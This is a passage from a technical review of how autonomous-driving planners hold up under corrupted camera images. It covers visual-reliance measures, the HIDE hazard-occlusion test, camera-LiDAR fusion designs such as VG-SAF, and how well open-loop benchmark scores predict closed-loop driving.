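The planner's visual reliance, R, is its score on clean images minus its score on grey ones. DriveBase+, for example, scores 91.27 on clean images and 52.97 on grey ones, so its R is 38.30. The remaining 53 points come from the ego state, the route command and what the network learned about typical driving, and 53 is a high score on a benchmark that leaves out trivial scenes.

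Planners with a higher R also tended to lose more performance under corruption. Fu and colleagues report Spearman correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between R and this loss, where 1 means that both measures rank the planners identically. The planner that loses the least may therefore be the one that depends least on its cameras. Reinforcement learning raised R in all seven before-and-after pairs of models they compared.

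Before reinforcement learning, NoRD is the clearest case of a planner that holds up under corruption but makes little use of its cameras. Averaged over motion blur, JPEG compression and noise, it loses only 0.30 points, less than any other model that Fu and colleagues tested. In rain, its score rises from 76.57 to 76.84. But its clean score is the lowest of the models tested, and grey images lower its score by only 18.6 points, compared with 43.3 to 49.6 for DriveBase and AutoVLA. With no usable image, NoRD still scores about 58, more than DriveBase+ does. After reinforcement learning, its clean score rises to 85.80, its R rises by 17.7 points, and its average loss under the same three corruptions rises to 0.77.

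Despite the correlation, a planner can both use its images and tolerate bad ones. Fu and colleagues compared DriveBase+ with a control trained for the same number of steps but without adapting its vision-language model to corrupted images. DriveBase+ had a slightly higher R, by 0.57 points, and lost 0.60 points less under strong blur and dimming. A smaller drop with higher reliance is much better evidence of robustness than a small drop alone.

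A grey image is an imperfect way to remove information, because planners never see one in normal training. The network may produce a strange plan instead of relying on the ego state, which would make R too high. A planner trained without images, such as AD-MLP, gives a fairer estimate of what motion data can achieve. Comparing the two would show how much of R comes from the unfamiliar input.

### Hiding the road user

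Testing a planner with blank images shows whether it uses its cameras at all, but not whether it uses them to see the car or pedestrian it might hit. Guo and Song designed HIDE to test the latter. They compare the planner's plans when lens dirt or glare covers a road user in the car's path with its plans when the dirt or glare is at the far left or right of the image.

They started from 5,043 nuScenes frames and kept those with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist within 35 metres ahead and no more than 2 metres to either side of the ego vehicle's heading. In many of these frames, the road user was a parked car on a curved road, which the ego vehicle would never approach. They therefore also required the nearest road user, which they call the hazard, to be within 2.5 metres of the path the human drove over the next five seconds. This left 691 scenes from 80 drives. The hazard is a car in 429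 of them and a pedestrian in 170.

In both placements, the dirt or glare has the same strength and height in the image. If the plan changes only when the dirt or glare covers the hazard, general loss of image quality is unlikely to be the cause.

#### AutoVLA goes farther and Qwen-Drive slows down

The table gives the main results for three planners. The first number in each cell is the change in collision rate from the planner's clean run, in percentage points, and the second is the change in the distance covered by the plan.

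| Condition | AutoVLA | Qwen-Drive | Impromptu-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens dirt on the hazard | +4.8 / +0.64 m | +0.6 / −1.10 m | 0.0 / +0.62 m |
| Lens dirt elsewhere | +0.7 / −0.03 m | −0.1 / +0.02 m | 0.0 / +0.42 m |
| Strong glare on the hazard | +4.8 / +0.85 m | +0.7 / −0.59 m | 0.0 / +0.38 m |
| Moderate glare elsewhere | −0.4 / +0.15 m | +2.8 / +0.41 m | 0.0 / +0.06 m |
| Fog | +4.1 / +0.07 m | +8.7 / +0.23 m | 0.0 / +0.63 m |

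AutoVLA's collision rate rises from 16.1% to 20.9% when dirt covers the hazard, but only to 16.9% when the dirt is elsewhere, an increase that could be due to chance. So AutoVLA does use the image to avoid some of these hazards. When it can't see them, it plans to drive farther on average instead of slowing down.

Qwen-Drive responds more safely to a hidden hazard. Its plans become 1.10 metres shorter, and its collision rate of 2.4% hardly changes. Impromptu-VLA goes slightly farther when the dirt covers the hazard than when the dirt is elsewhere. It plans only three seconds ahead and had no collisions in any condition, so the test can't show whether this makes it less safe.

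Moderate glare away from the hazard is an exception for Qwen-Drive, raising its collision rate by a statistically significant 2.8 points. HIDE's glare also adds a faint veil over the whole frame, wherever the glare is centred. Fog, which harms Qwen-Drive most, also reduces contrast throughout the image. The planner may slow down when an area is obviously blocked but not when the whole image loses contrast.

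#### How the new collisions happen

In scenes where AutoVLA collides only when dirt covers the hazard, 92.3% of plans go farther than the clean plan, by 5.4 metres on average. Guo and Song take this as evidence that the planner keeps or increases its speed. However, a plan that hits something ahead will nearly always have gone farther than one that stopped short of it, and even in rain, which barely changed the collision rate, the share is 76.7%. The average over all scenes is better evidence because it doesn't depend on selecting the collisions. On that measure, plans go 0.64 metres farther than the clean plan when dirt covers the hazard and 0.03 metres less far when the dirt is elsewhere.

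Guo and Song attribute AutoVLA's collisions on clean images to the planner keeping its speed as it approaches a stopped car. This would fit the ego-state shortcut, but it can hardly explain most of the collisions. Their breakdown by speed implies that about 92 of the 111 occurred in scenes where the ego vehicle was moving at less than 0.5 metres per second. At that speed it would travel at most 2.5 metres in five seconds, so in most of these scenes AutoVLA must have planned to pull away towards the vehicle in front.

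Covering the hazard with dirt makes the same mistake more common, raising the collision rate by 8.1 points when the car is stopped and by 2.9 points when it is moving. In a typical new collision, the car would be waiting behind another vehicle, and AutoVLA would plan to drive off once dirt hid that vehicle. The ego state is identical in both runs, so only the image can have made AutoVLA plan to wait in the clean run. AutoVLA fails here because it relies on the image and doesn't plan more cautiously when its view is blocked.

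#### The size and position of the patch

The two placements differ in how much of the road they hide, as well as in whether they hide the hazard. At the strength used, the patch of dirt is a disc about 790 pixels wide in an image 1,600 pixels wide. Over a hazard ahead, it also covers much of the road and the lane markings. Near the edge of the image, it mostly hides buildings, pavements and parked cars, and about a seventh of it falls outside the frame.

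Some of the difference between the placements could therefore come from losing the view of the road, which the clean side cameras don't replace. Guo and Song could check this by placing the same central patch in scenes with no road user in the path. If the plans in those scenes also went farther, the missing road view would be part of the cause.

#### Clean earlier frames

AutoVLA and Qwen-Drive receive the current frame and three earlier ones, which cover the previous 1.5 seconds. Strong glare over the hazard in all four frames raises AutoVLA's collision rate to 20.9%. If the glare affects only the current frame, the rate is 16.6%, which is not statistically distinguishable from the rate with clean images. The earlier frames still show the hazard, so the planner can avoid it without seeing it in the latest image.

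The plans still change considerably when only one frame has glare. They go 0.87 metres farther on average, about the same as with glare in all four frames. The share of plans whose position comes within 2 metres of the hazard's position rises from 10.9% on clean images to 14.4%, compared with 18.5% when every frame has glare. The clean frames prevent most of the extra collisions but not all of the extra close passes. Researchers should therefore report how many input frames a robustness test corrupts, since a single bad frame is a much easier test than several seconds of fog.

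#### Real rain and darkness

Guo and Song repeated the test with lens dirt on real rain and night recordings. The table shows how much the collision rate and planned distance change when the dirt moves from the side of the image to the hazard.

| Recordings | AutoVLA | Qwen-Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Day | +4.8 / +0.80 m | +1.7 / −1.06 m |
| Rain | +2.2 / +1.10 m | −0.6 / −1.84 m |
| Night | +4.4 / +2.75 m | +9.0 / −0.51 m |

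At night, covering the hazard makes AutoVLA's plans 2.75 metres longer, more than three times the effect by day. Qwen-Drive still slows down, but only half as much as in daylight, which is not enough to keep its collision rate from rising by 9 points. The simulated dirt is dark brown, so at night it may look like ordinary darkness and give the planner little sign that something is blocking the view.

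In real rain, the changes in planned distance are statistically significant, but the changes in collision rate are not. The test had fewer than 190 rain scenes, compared with about 1,000 night scenes, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

With no added dirt, AutoVLA's collision rate is 35.5% in the rain scenes and 15.7% in the daytime scenes, while Qwen-Drive's is 1.1% in rain and 3.5% in daytime. The rain and daytime scenes differ in more than weather, so these gaps don't measure the effect of rain alone.

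#### Fog on new scenes

Fog raises Qwen-Drive's collision rate from 2.4% to 11.1% on the original scenes, the largest increase for any planner and condition in the main HIDE test. But on 599 held-out scenes, the rate is 5.2% both with and without fog. AutoVLA's rate rises from 19.8% to 20.8% on those scenes, which isn't a significant increase.

The two sets differ in lighting. Guo and Song drew the held-out scenes at random from the rain, night and extra day recordings, and judging by the available numbers, roughly three quarters were probably filmed at night. Their simulated fog adds the same light grey glow at any hour, whereas real fog on an unlit road stays dark except around lamps. The simulated fog may even help the planner at night by making the poor visibility obvious. Splitting the held-out results into day and night would test this guess.

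Lens dirt that covers the hazard barely affects Qwen-Drive's collision rate on the original scenes, but raises it from 5.2% to 13.4% on the held-out ones. Whether fog or a blocked view harms Qwen-Drive more therefore depends on the scenes.

### Why Qwen-Drive looks resistant to fog on NAVSIM

On NAVSIM, fog lowers Qwen-Drive's score by only 1.5 points, from 90.5 to 89.0. This may be compatible with the 8.7-point increase in its collision rate on HIDE's original scenes, though the two results seem to contradict each other.

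Every HIDE scene has a road user in the car's path. Such scenes make up 691 of the 5,043 frames that Guo and Song started with, or about 14%. Suppose that NAVSIM has a similar share, that fog adds collisions only in those scenes, and that the effect there is the same as in HIDE:

0.14 × 8.7 ≈ 1.2 extra collisions per 100 scenes

A collision reduces a score of about 90 to zero, so the average would fall by roughly 1.1 points, compared with a measured loss of 1.5. A serious weakness in the scenes where the camera matters most can therefore look like mild degradation in an average over all scenes.

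The real share of such scenes in NAVSIM could be quite different, since the benchmark filters out the simplest driving. Its planning horizon is also a second shorter than HIDE's, which would leave out some late collisions. The two studies made their fog differently. They may also have used different model weights, since Fu and colleagues tested versions of Qwen-Drive trained for NAVSIM, while Guo and Song ran the model on nuScenes. Separately scoring the NAVSIM scenes that have a road user in the path would show whether the calculation is right.

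Qwen-Drive's resistance to fog on NAVSIM is less likely to come from ignoring its cameras. On HIDE, its plans become more than a metre shorter when dirt covers the hazard but stay the same when the dirt is elsewhere, so the image clearly affects its speed.

The same reasoning fails for AutoVLA. Fog raises its collision rate on HIDE by 4.1 points, which would mean a loss of about half a point on NAVSIM, but the actual loss is 30.3 points. HIDE's collision rate includes only collisions with other road users. The fog on NAVSIM must cause other failures, such as leaving the road, or affect AutoVLA's images much more severely than the fog on HIDE does.

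### Controls for a corruption test

A corruption test should include a run with no usable images, on the same scenes and with the same measure. The share of the planner's visual contribution that the corruption removes is then

S = (loss under corruption) / (loss with no usable images)

The table gives S for four planners. The VAD figures are based on L2 error and the others on PDMS. AutoVLA's value is a range because Fu and colleagues report its visual reliance together with DriveBase's.

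| Planner | Loss in snow | Loss with no usable images | S in snow | S in fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD with ego state in its final stage | 0.08 m | 0.09 m | 89% | 89% |
| AutoVLA | 32.6 points | 43.3 to 49.6 points | 66% to 75% | 61% to 70% |
| NoRD before reinforcement learning | 3.4 points | 18.6 points | 18% | 25% |
| DriveBase+ | 5.3 points | 38.3 points | 14% | 5% |

NoRD loses fewer points than DriveBase+ in snow, but it loses a larger share (S) of what its cameras contribute. VAD's L2 error increases only slightly, but its S is the worst in the table. That value is imprecise, since rounding to the nearest centimetre alone allows anything from 78% to 100%. If a planner performs almost as well without images, the test can't measure its robustness to degraded images.

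Researchers should also train a planner that receives only motion data, as a baseline. In snow, VAD has an L2 error of 0.45 metres, so on this measure it does worse than Ego-MLP, a motion-only planner with an error of 0.35 metres. A planner that does worse than this baseline under a corruption is no longer getting a net benefit from its sensors, even if its performance has degraded only slightly.

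Studies that compare planners should give each one the same ego state and motion history. Running each planner again with a false or missing speed would show how much it depends on that input. This dependence matters because a real storm can degrade the speed reading and the images together.

The test scenes need as much care as the inputs, because averages over ordinary driving favour planners that continue straight ahead. For instance, Li and colleagues found that teaching their camera planner to recognize the road layout lowered its collision rate in turns from 2.25% to 0.78% but raised it on straight routes from 0.40% to 0.91%. Since turns made up only 13% of the evaluation scenes, the overall collision rate rose. Separate results for turns, for roads with someone in the path and for empty roads would show where the images affect driving performance.

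The best control for scenes with a hazard is a matched pair. Cercola and colleagues compare scenes with and without the obstacle, and Guo and Song hide either the hazard or another part of the image. If a planner responds to the hazard in clean images and almost as well in fog, it can still use its camera input in fog. Researchers should repeat both conditions on new scenes, by day and at night, because HIDE's fog result didn't carry over to its held-out set.

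Neither of the two most detailed studies combines these controls. Fu and colleagues measured visual reliance but did not separate out the scenes that have a road user in the path. Guo and Song selected those scenes but ran no test with all the images blank. Running the 691 HIDE scenes with grey images would combine the two controls with little effort and show how many hazards each planner avoids only because of its camera images.

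## Whether LiDAR makes up for a degraded camera

Cameras and LiDAR work on different physical principles, so a condition that disables one may still leave the planner with usable data from the other. LiDAR works as well at night as by day and measures distance directly, but it misses most of the colours and markings that a camera records.

### The argument for redundancy

Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, quantifies this argument. Suppose a car has two systems that can each drive safely alone, one using only cameras and the other only radar and LiDAR. If each has a 0.00002 chance of failing in an hour, which Weast gives as the hourly rate at which human drivers cause injury accidents, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in that hour is 0.00002², or 4 in 10 billion. Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, also separates its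 camera subsystem from its LiDAR and radar subsystem and multiplies their probabilities of missing an object.

The multiplication is correct only if the failures are independent, and bad weather can cause both at once. Suppose that 1% of driving hours are foggy, and that each system fails in 10% of foggy hours but only 0.01% of clear ones. Each then fails in about 0.11% of all hours, and p² would predict a double failure in about one hour per 830,000. The actual rate is

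0.01 × 0.1² + 0.99 × 0.0001² ≈ 0.0001

or one hour in 10,000, about 80 times as often. On this reasoning, LiDAR should help most in darkness, which affects only the camera, and less in fog and snow.

Some evidence suggests that the two sensors fail differently. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) found that camera corruptions tended to make a real car's steering output erratic, while LiDAR corruptions mainly made the software miss objects. But the camera system was an end-to-end network and the LiDAR system was modular, so their designs could also explain the difference. None of the tests combined the two sensors.

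Weast's calculation also assumes two complete driving systems, but most planners with both sensors combine them in one network. Weast warns that the sensors in such a network overlap but are not independent, because the network needs all of them to work. If mud covers the lens, the network must give more weight to the LiDAR. Clean data does little to train it to do this, because both sensors are always good.

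A second sensor can also add false alarms. If a car brakes whenever either system detects an obstacle, its chance of missing one is the product of the two systems' miss probabilities, but its false alarm rate is roughly the sum of theirs. This matters in fog and snow, which create false LiDAR points close to the car.

### How much planners use LiDAR in clear air

LiDAR can replace lost image information only if the planner has learned to use it. *TransFuser* (2022) describes a planner that combines the two sensors through cross-attention, which lets features from each sensor draw on relevant features from the other. On CARLA's public leaderboard, its driving score was 61.18, compared with 45.20 for a version without LiDAR. The version with LiDAR completed more of its routes (87% against 66%), but the infraction penalty factor was almost the same for both.

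LiDAR may compensate less for a degraded camera on NAVSIM. *NAVSIM* (2024) suggests that TransFuser's LiDAR matters less there than its wide front view, partly because the benchmark ignores certain collisions from behind. A planner that gains little from LiDAR in clear air may also gain little from it when the camera images fail. Replacing the point cloud with an empty one would measure how much the planner relies on LiDAR, just as grey images measure how much it relies on the camera.

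### RoboDriveVLM's LiDAR and radar images

Liao and colleagues' planner, RoboDriveVLM, uses a vision-language model that accepts several images but not point clouds, so they draw the LiDAR and radar data as pictures. The software places the points in a common coordinate system, removes those on the ground and draws the rest from above. The colour channels of the LiDAR picture encode height, and lines on the radar picture show the velocities that the radar measured.

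The model receives both pictures and the camera images, each with a text prompt, and writes out a trajectory. Fine-tuning teaches it to place what it recognizes in the camera images, and the speeds from the radar, on the LiDAR map. Painted lane markings probably don't appear on that map because the software removes points on the ground, so the model still depends on its cameras to detect them.

The table compares this model with its camera-only variant at the hard severity level.

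| Condition | L2, camera only | L2, all sensors | Collisions, camera only | Collisions, all sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.43 m | 0.39 m | 0.18% | 0.14% |
| Fog | 0.75 m | 0.44 m | 0.39% | 0.21% |
| Brightness | 0.61 m | 0.43 m | 0.29% | 0.16% |
| Motion | 0.55 m | 0.42 m | 0.24% | 0.18% |
| Rain | 0.52 m | 0.42 m | 0.22% | 0.19% |
| Snow | 0.51 m | 0.43 m | 0.22% | 0.18% |
| Darkness | 0.89 m | 0.91 m | 0.45% | 0.46% |

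In fog, the extra sensors reduce the added error from 32 centimetres to 5, even though the simulated fog also degrades the LiDAR. They limit the increase in collisions less consistently. Hard snow adds 0.04 percentage points to the collision rate of both models, and hard rain adds slightly more to the rate of the model with all sensors than to that of the other model. In snow and rain, the model with all sensors has a lower collision rate only because its rate was already lower on clean data.

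#### The failure in hard darkness

LiDAR should compensate most easily for darkness, because Liao and colleagues left the LiDAR data clean in this test. At the easy and mid levels, the extra sensors make up for the dark images: the full model's error stays at 0.39 and 0.40 metres, while the camera-only model's error rises to 0.51 and 0.56. At the hard level, both models fail. Their errors are within 5 centimetres of each other at one, two and three seconds, so LiDAR and radar seem to give the full model little or no benefit.

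The full model's average error of 0.91 metres is even higher than the 0.83 metres that Li and colleagues measured for driving straight ahead at the current speed. This failure is hidden in the average over the three levels of darkness, where the full model still does better, at 0.57 metres against 0.65.

The most likely explanation is that the model keeps relying on the camera after the images have become useless. Nothing in its design measures image quality, and Liao and colleagues don't mention fine-tuning it on corrupted images, so it had little chance to learn when to rely more on the LiDAR. In hard fog, the images may still look enough like the training data for the model to combine them sensibly with data from the other sensors.

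Alternatively, the LiDAR and radar pictures may be useful only alongside a readable camera image. Liao and colleagues could tell these explanations apart by removing the camera images. If the error fell well below 0.91 metres, that would mean the dark images were misleading the planner. The experiment should be easy because their test-time adaptation method already produces trajectories from LiDAR alone, but they don't report how accurate those trajectories are. A mistake in the evaluation seems less likely, since the adapted model also has an error of 0.88 metres in hard darkness.

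#### LiDAR or radar

These results can't show how much of the benefit comes from LiDAR, because Liao and colleagues added radar at the same time. They describe no radar corruption, so radar was probably the only clean sensor in the fog test. That would be reasonable, since fog affects radar much less than it affects light, but radar could then account for much of the improvement.

Radar may also reveal the car's own speed, because a parked car appears to approach at that speed unless the software subtracts it. Liao and colleagues don't say whether theirs does. Speed alone predicts much of the path on nuScenes, so radar could lower the L2 error without helping the planner avoid collisions. Testing the cameras with LiDAR and with radar separately would show how much each contributes. This matters in practice because the extra inputs increase the running time by 28%.

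### Variance-guided fusion

A planner could shift weight between the camera and LiDAR more reliably if it explicitly estimated the quality of each. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents such a planner, VG-SAF, which uses one front camera and a LiDAR scanner. VG-SAF estimates reliability separately for each part of the data, so it can ignore a muddy patch of the image and still use the rest.

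#### Estimating reliability

During training, software corrupts clean data with one of eight camera faults, such as low light, or one of five LiDAR faults, such as a blocked sector. It also records a mask M, whose values range from 0 for an untouched pixel to 1 for a destroyed one.

One network interprets the camera image and another interprets the LiDAR data. Besides its normal outputs, such as object classes and distances, each network predicts a variance V, which is high where the data are unreliable. Training pushes the variance on damaged data towards

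V_target = V_clean · exp(α·M)

For the camera networks, α is 3, so the target variance is 4.5 times the clean variance for a half-damaged pixel and 20 times for a destroyed one. For the LiDAR object detector, α is 4.6, so the target variance is 100 times the clean variance for fully degraded input.

Networks can also learn a variance from their own prediction errors, without a mask. Tao and colleagues use the mask because prediction errors don't always show where the image is damaged. A network may correctly predict a plain stretch of road even when mud hides it.

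#### Weighting the two sensors

VG-SAF multiplies the features in each cell of each sensor's feature map by a local gate:

g = exp(−η·V)

The gain η is a positive number learned in training. If η were 0.3, a cell with a variance of 1 would keep 74% of its strength, and one with a variance of 12 would keep 3%.

The planner also divides its trust between the sensors. The camera's share is

t_camera = exp(−k_c·s_c) / [exp(−k_c·s_c) + exp(−k_l·s_l)]

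where k_c and k_l are learned gains for the camera and LiDAR, and s_c and s_l are the 25th percentiles of each sensor's variance. Mud over half the lens barely changes the 25th percentile, because many cells are still clean, so the local gate handles it. A blackout raises the variance everywhere and shifts trust to the LiDAR. Tao and colleagues keep each sensor's share between 15% and 85%, since even a badly degraded image might still show a traffic light.

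The planner multiplies each sensor's gated features by that sensor's share of the trust, then combines the results to produce four waypoints. It also outputs an overall uncertainty, which a safety controller could use to slow the car.

#### Results in CARLA

Tao and colleagues compared VG-SAF with TransFuser, a planner that always weights both sensors equally, and a planner that has only the corrupted sensor. They tested the planners on 36 CARLA routes that average 1.5 kilometres, with a fault that lasted the whole route. The table gives driving scores averaged over three runs.

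| Planner | Camera corrupted | LiDAR corrupted | Both corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted sensor only | 18.4 | 16.8 | – |
| Equal weights | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| VG-SAF | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

Adding a clean LiDAR to a corrupted camera gave no benefit when the planner weighted both sensors equally. It scored lower than with the corrupted camera alone, though the difference is within the variation between runs. TransFuser and VG-SAF did much better with the same two sensors, so how a planner combines its sensors can matter more than whether it has a second one.

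VG-SAF leads TransFuser in all three comparisons, by 8.5 to 13.7 points, but the scores varied by 5 to 7 points between runs. If the runs are independent, the leads are 1.7 to 2.6 standard errors. With only three runs per planner, none of the leads would be statistically significant on its own at the 5% level.

Tao and colleagues give no driving scores for clean sensors, so it isn't clear how much the faults hurt each planner, or whether VG-SAF simply drives better in general. They also don't say clearly whether the other planners trained on the same simulated faults. An ablation provides some evidence that the weighting itself helps. When both sensors were about half corrupted, the median waypoint error was about 1.3 metres with the gates and trust weights switched off, 0.4 with only the trust weights, and 0.3 with both. But the planner had trained with both mechanisms, so switching them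 off probably made it worse than a planner trained without them.

#### The camera keeps too much weight

VG-SAF reduces the weight on a corrupted sensor, but not always by enough. With 90% corruption of only the LiDAR, the average weight on LiDAR features falls from 0.25 to 0.01. With the same corruption of only the camera, the weight on camera features falls from 0.50 to 0.38, which is still above the 0.34 given to the intact LiDAR. When both are corrupted, the camera's weight rises. Tao and colleagues attribute this to the LiDAR variance, which responds more strongly to corruption.

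The imbalance is greatest in conditions like the one in which RoboDriveVLM failed. Simulated low light raises VG-SAF's camera variance about sevenfold but lowers the camera's share of the trust by only 0.01. In one example, TransFuser left the road on a low-light route that VG-SAF completed, probably thanks to VG-SAF's local gate, but there are no driving scores for low light alone.

The test also doesn't address the main weakness of the redundancy argument, which is that a single condition can degrade both sensors at once. Fog, for example, would leave neither sensor with reliable information about distant objects. The software instead picked the camera fault and the LiDAR fault independently for each route, such as motion blur with a dirty scanner. The faults also came from the 13 types used in training, though with new random patterns and sometimes greater severity.

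### Evidence from perception

Perception tests cover more combinations of faults than planner tests, but they don't score the planned path. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) found that most detectors using both sensors failed when the LiDAR was disrupted, because the camera added much less than the LiDAR. Dong and colleagues found in 2023 that such detectors withstood corruption better than single-sensor ones, but that those that handled corrupted images well tended to handle corrupted point clouds less well. Newer designs can do better, and *DepthFusion* (2025) reports an average loss of 4.6 points in nuScenes detection score under a similar set of corruptions.

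*MSC-Bench* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested six object detectors and four networks that draw road maps, all of which use both cameras and LiDAR. The table shows the percentage of their accuracy on clean data that five of these models kept, averaged over three severity levels. The "views lost" test removes two, four or five of the six camera views, and the "beams lost" test removes 8, 16 or 20 LiDAR beams.

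| Network | Task | Views lost | Beams lost | Both lost | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMT | Detection | 72 | 65 | 48 | 80 | 83 |
| TransFusion | Detection | 72 | 40 | 38 | 76 | 73 |
| BEVFusion | Detection | 64 | 30 | 30 | 75 | 75 |
| MapTR | Maps | 63 | 63 | 33 | 68 | 20 |
| GeMap | Maps | 46 | 89 | 32 | 64 | 20 |

#### One sensor or both

GeMap's LiDAR makes up for part of the missing camera images. Losing LiDAR beams lowers its accuracy by 11% when all cameras work, but by 30% of the remaining accuracy when most views are already missing. TransFusion's cameras contribute very little once it has lost LiDAR beams. Its accuracy is then 40% of the clean value, and losing camera views as well lowers it only to 38%.

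BEVFusion's results are suspicious. For all six combinations of camera and LiDAR faults, its score is within 0.01 points of its score with the LiDAR fault alone, even though losing camera views alone reduces its accuracy by over a third. Either BEVFusion doesn't use its cameras once the LiDAR is damaged, or something went wrong in the evaluation.

Which sensor matters more also depends on the task. The object detectors TransFusion and BEVFusion degrade most when they lose LiDAR beams, which help locate objects, while the mapping model GeMap degrades most when it loses images, which show painted lines. A planner needs both kinds of information, because LiDAR might locate the car ahead in the dark but would not show whether the traffic light is red.

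Hao and colleagues used the same visibility (300, 150 or 50 metres) for the image fog and the LiDAR fog, so their test avoids RoboDriveBench's mismatch between the sensors. The detectors' accuracy was stable at 300 and 150 metres but fell sharply at 50 metres. In snow, all four map networks had less than a quarter of their accuracy on clean data. A second sensor helps much less when the same weather degrades both, which is consistent with the redundancy argument.

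#### Misaligned sensors

Combining two sensors can also cause planning errors when both produce sharp data. The software needs the exact mounting position and angle of each sensor, and the exact time of each measurement. If the LiDAR is turned by 3 degrees relative to the camera, an object 30 metres away appears 1.6 metres to the side. If the LiDAR data arrive a tenth of a second late, a car crossing at 10 metres per second appears a metre out of place. The planner might then register two cars, or assign the right label to the wrong position.

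Misalignment is common enough to matter. Dong and colleagues note that bumps can shift the sensors and that the team behind the ONCE driving dataset had to recalibrate almost every day. *MultiCorrupt* adds that sensors often record at different rates. In MSC-Bench, detectors kept 68% to 81% of their accuracy on clean data under rotations of 1 to 3 degrees, and 82% to 86% under delays. The rotations affected only 20% to 60% of the data, so the loss on the affected frames was probably much larger.

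VG-SAF would probably not detect misalignment between the camera and LiDAR, because it evaluates each sensor separately and wasn't trained on that fault. To detect it, a planner would have to compare the two sensors' data, for example by checking whether a car's edges in the image line up with its edges in the point cloud.

RoboDriveBench's motion corruption incidentally tests misalignment between sensors, because it adds pose errors only to the LiDAR data. At the hard setting, these errors probably shift the apparent position of a car 30 metres ahead by about 3 metres, yet RoboDriveVLM's L2 error rises by only 3 centimetres. The planner may be correcting the position with its cameras and radar. It may also make little use of LiDAR positions in the many nuScenes scenes where it can continue straight ahead.

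*LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving* (2022) found much greater sensitivity in a real car, using networks that steered from either camera images or LiDAR data drawn as an image. Moving the scanner from the centre of the roof to the front made the LiDAR network drive considerably worse, even after the researchers adjusted the crop to compensate. Shifting the crop by one pixel changed the car's position on the road. Each network used only one sensor, so the experiment doesn't show whether a second sensor would have corrected the error.

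## From recorded frames to closed-loop driving

Most of the degradation figures so far come from open-loop tests, so they don't show whether an error would grow or shrink once the car follows its own plans.

### A one-degree heading error

Suppose a car drives at 10 metres per second on a straight road, and fog makes its planner aim 1 degree too far left in every frame. Each plan is then off by 17, 35 and 52 centimetres after one, two and three seconds. The average L2 error is 35 centimetres, about a third of UniAD's error on clean data, averaged the same way.

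If nothing corrects this bias, the car drifts left by 17 centimetres every second. A car 2 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has 75 centimetres of space on each side, so it crosses the line after 4.3 seconds.

A planner that notices it is off centre will steer back. Suppose it aims at the middle of the lane L metres ahead. When the car is y metres off centre, this turns the heading back by about y/L radians, and the offset after t seconds is

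y(t) = δ·L·(1 − exp(−v·t/L))

where δ is the bias in radians and v the speed. The table uses L = 15 metres.

| Time | Offset without correction | Offset with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.17 m | 0.13 m |
| 3 s | 0.52 m | 0.23 m |
| 5 s | 0.87 m | 0.25 m |
| 10 s | 1.75 m | 0.26 m |

An open-loop test gives both planners the same error because it always starts them where the human drove, in the middle of the lane, with nothing to correct. It therefore measures a planner's bias but not its correction. Fog can affect both the bias and the correction, for instance by hiding the lane markings. If fog weakened the correction to a third of its strength (L = 45 metres), the car would end up 79 centimetres off centre and over the line, but the open-loop error would stay the same.

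Unfamiliar views add to the danger. Human drivers rarely stray far from the middle of the lane, so recorded training data contain few images from other positions, and a planner may make larger errors there. If each metre off centre adds a further heading error of a radians in the wrong direction, the offset changes at the rate

dy/dt = v·(δ + a·y − y/L)

The car still settles if a is smaller than 1/L, but the offset grows exponentially if a is larger. For L = 15 metres, the limit is about 3.8 degrees of extra error per metre.

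An error can also do little harm in closed-loop driving. Suppose the planner makes ten plans a second, and the 1-degree error points left or right at random each time. In an open-loop test, these plans score as badly as the biased ones. On the road, the errors mostly cancel, and after ten seconds the car is typically about 17 centimetres off centre, even without any correction. A corruption that changes at random from frame to frame might therefore do less harm to steering than its L2 error suggests.

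The same reasoning applies to collisions late in a plan. In Guo and Song's clean runs, almost all of AutoVLA's collisions began more than three seconds into the plan. On the road, the planner would replace that plan many times before then. But replanning doesn't help much if the cause persists, as when dirt on the lens hides the same car in every frame.

Open-loop tests usually score each plan on its own, although sudden changes between plans would make a real car jerk. The second version of NAVSIM measures consistency between plans with a metric called extended comfort. Fu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised the PDMS of planners in the ReCogDrive family but lowered their extended comfort from above 85 to between 21 and 28. Those results are for clean images, and corrupted images could make the plans even less consistent.

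### How well open-loop scores predict closed-loop scores

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for 15 planners, eight of which have scores on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. NAVSIM's PDMS and Bench2Drive's closed-loop driving score rank these eight in nearly the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90 (p = 0.002). Only three of the 28 pairs change order.

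L2 error predicts driving scores much less well. Across seven planners, Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 between the two, where −1 would mean that a lower error always went with a higher score. The values in their table give −0.14. With seven planners, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. UniAD has the lowest L2 error of the seven, at 0.73 metres, but the second-lowest driving score.

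PDMS predicts the order of the planners better than the gaps between them. SafeDrive and SparseDriveV2 have nearly equal PDMS, at 91.6 and 92.0, but their driving scores are 66.8 and 89.2. Wang and colleagues attribute this gap to SafeDrive's caution. SafeDrive has the best collision and road-keeping scores of the eight planners but makes less progress, and CARLA can penalize slow driving. This explanation is doubtful because they also write that the scoring rules behind these results report slow driving separately instead of deducting it from the driving score.

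Ego progress predicts the closed-loop driving score better than any other PDMS term, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.45 for avoiding at-fault collisions. The collision term varies little among these planners (97.8 to 99.5), which partly explains its low correlation. Wang and colleagues suggest that small delays may also add up. A slightly slow car loses about 2% of its progress score over four seconds, but on a longer route it can miss a green light, wait through the red and run out of time. A planner that sensibly slows in fog could lose points in the same way.

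Eight planners are a small sample, and Wang and colleagues put the variation in driving score between runs of the same planner at about 5 points. A planner with a higher PDMS usually drives better in simulation, but all the scores come from clean images, so a planner that loses ten points of PDMS in snow may not drive like one that scores ten points lower in clear air.

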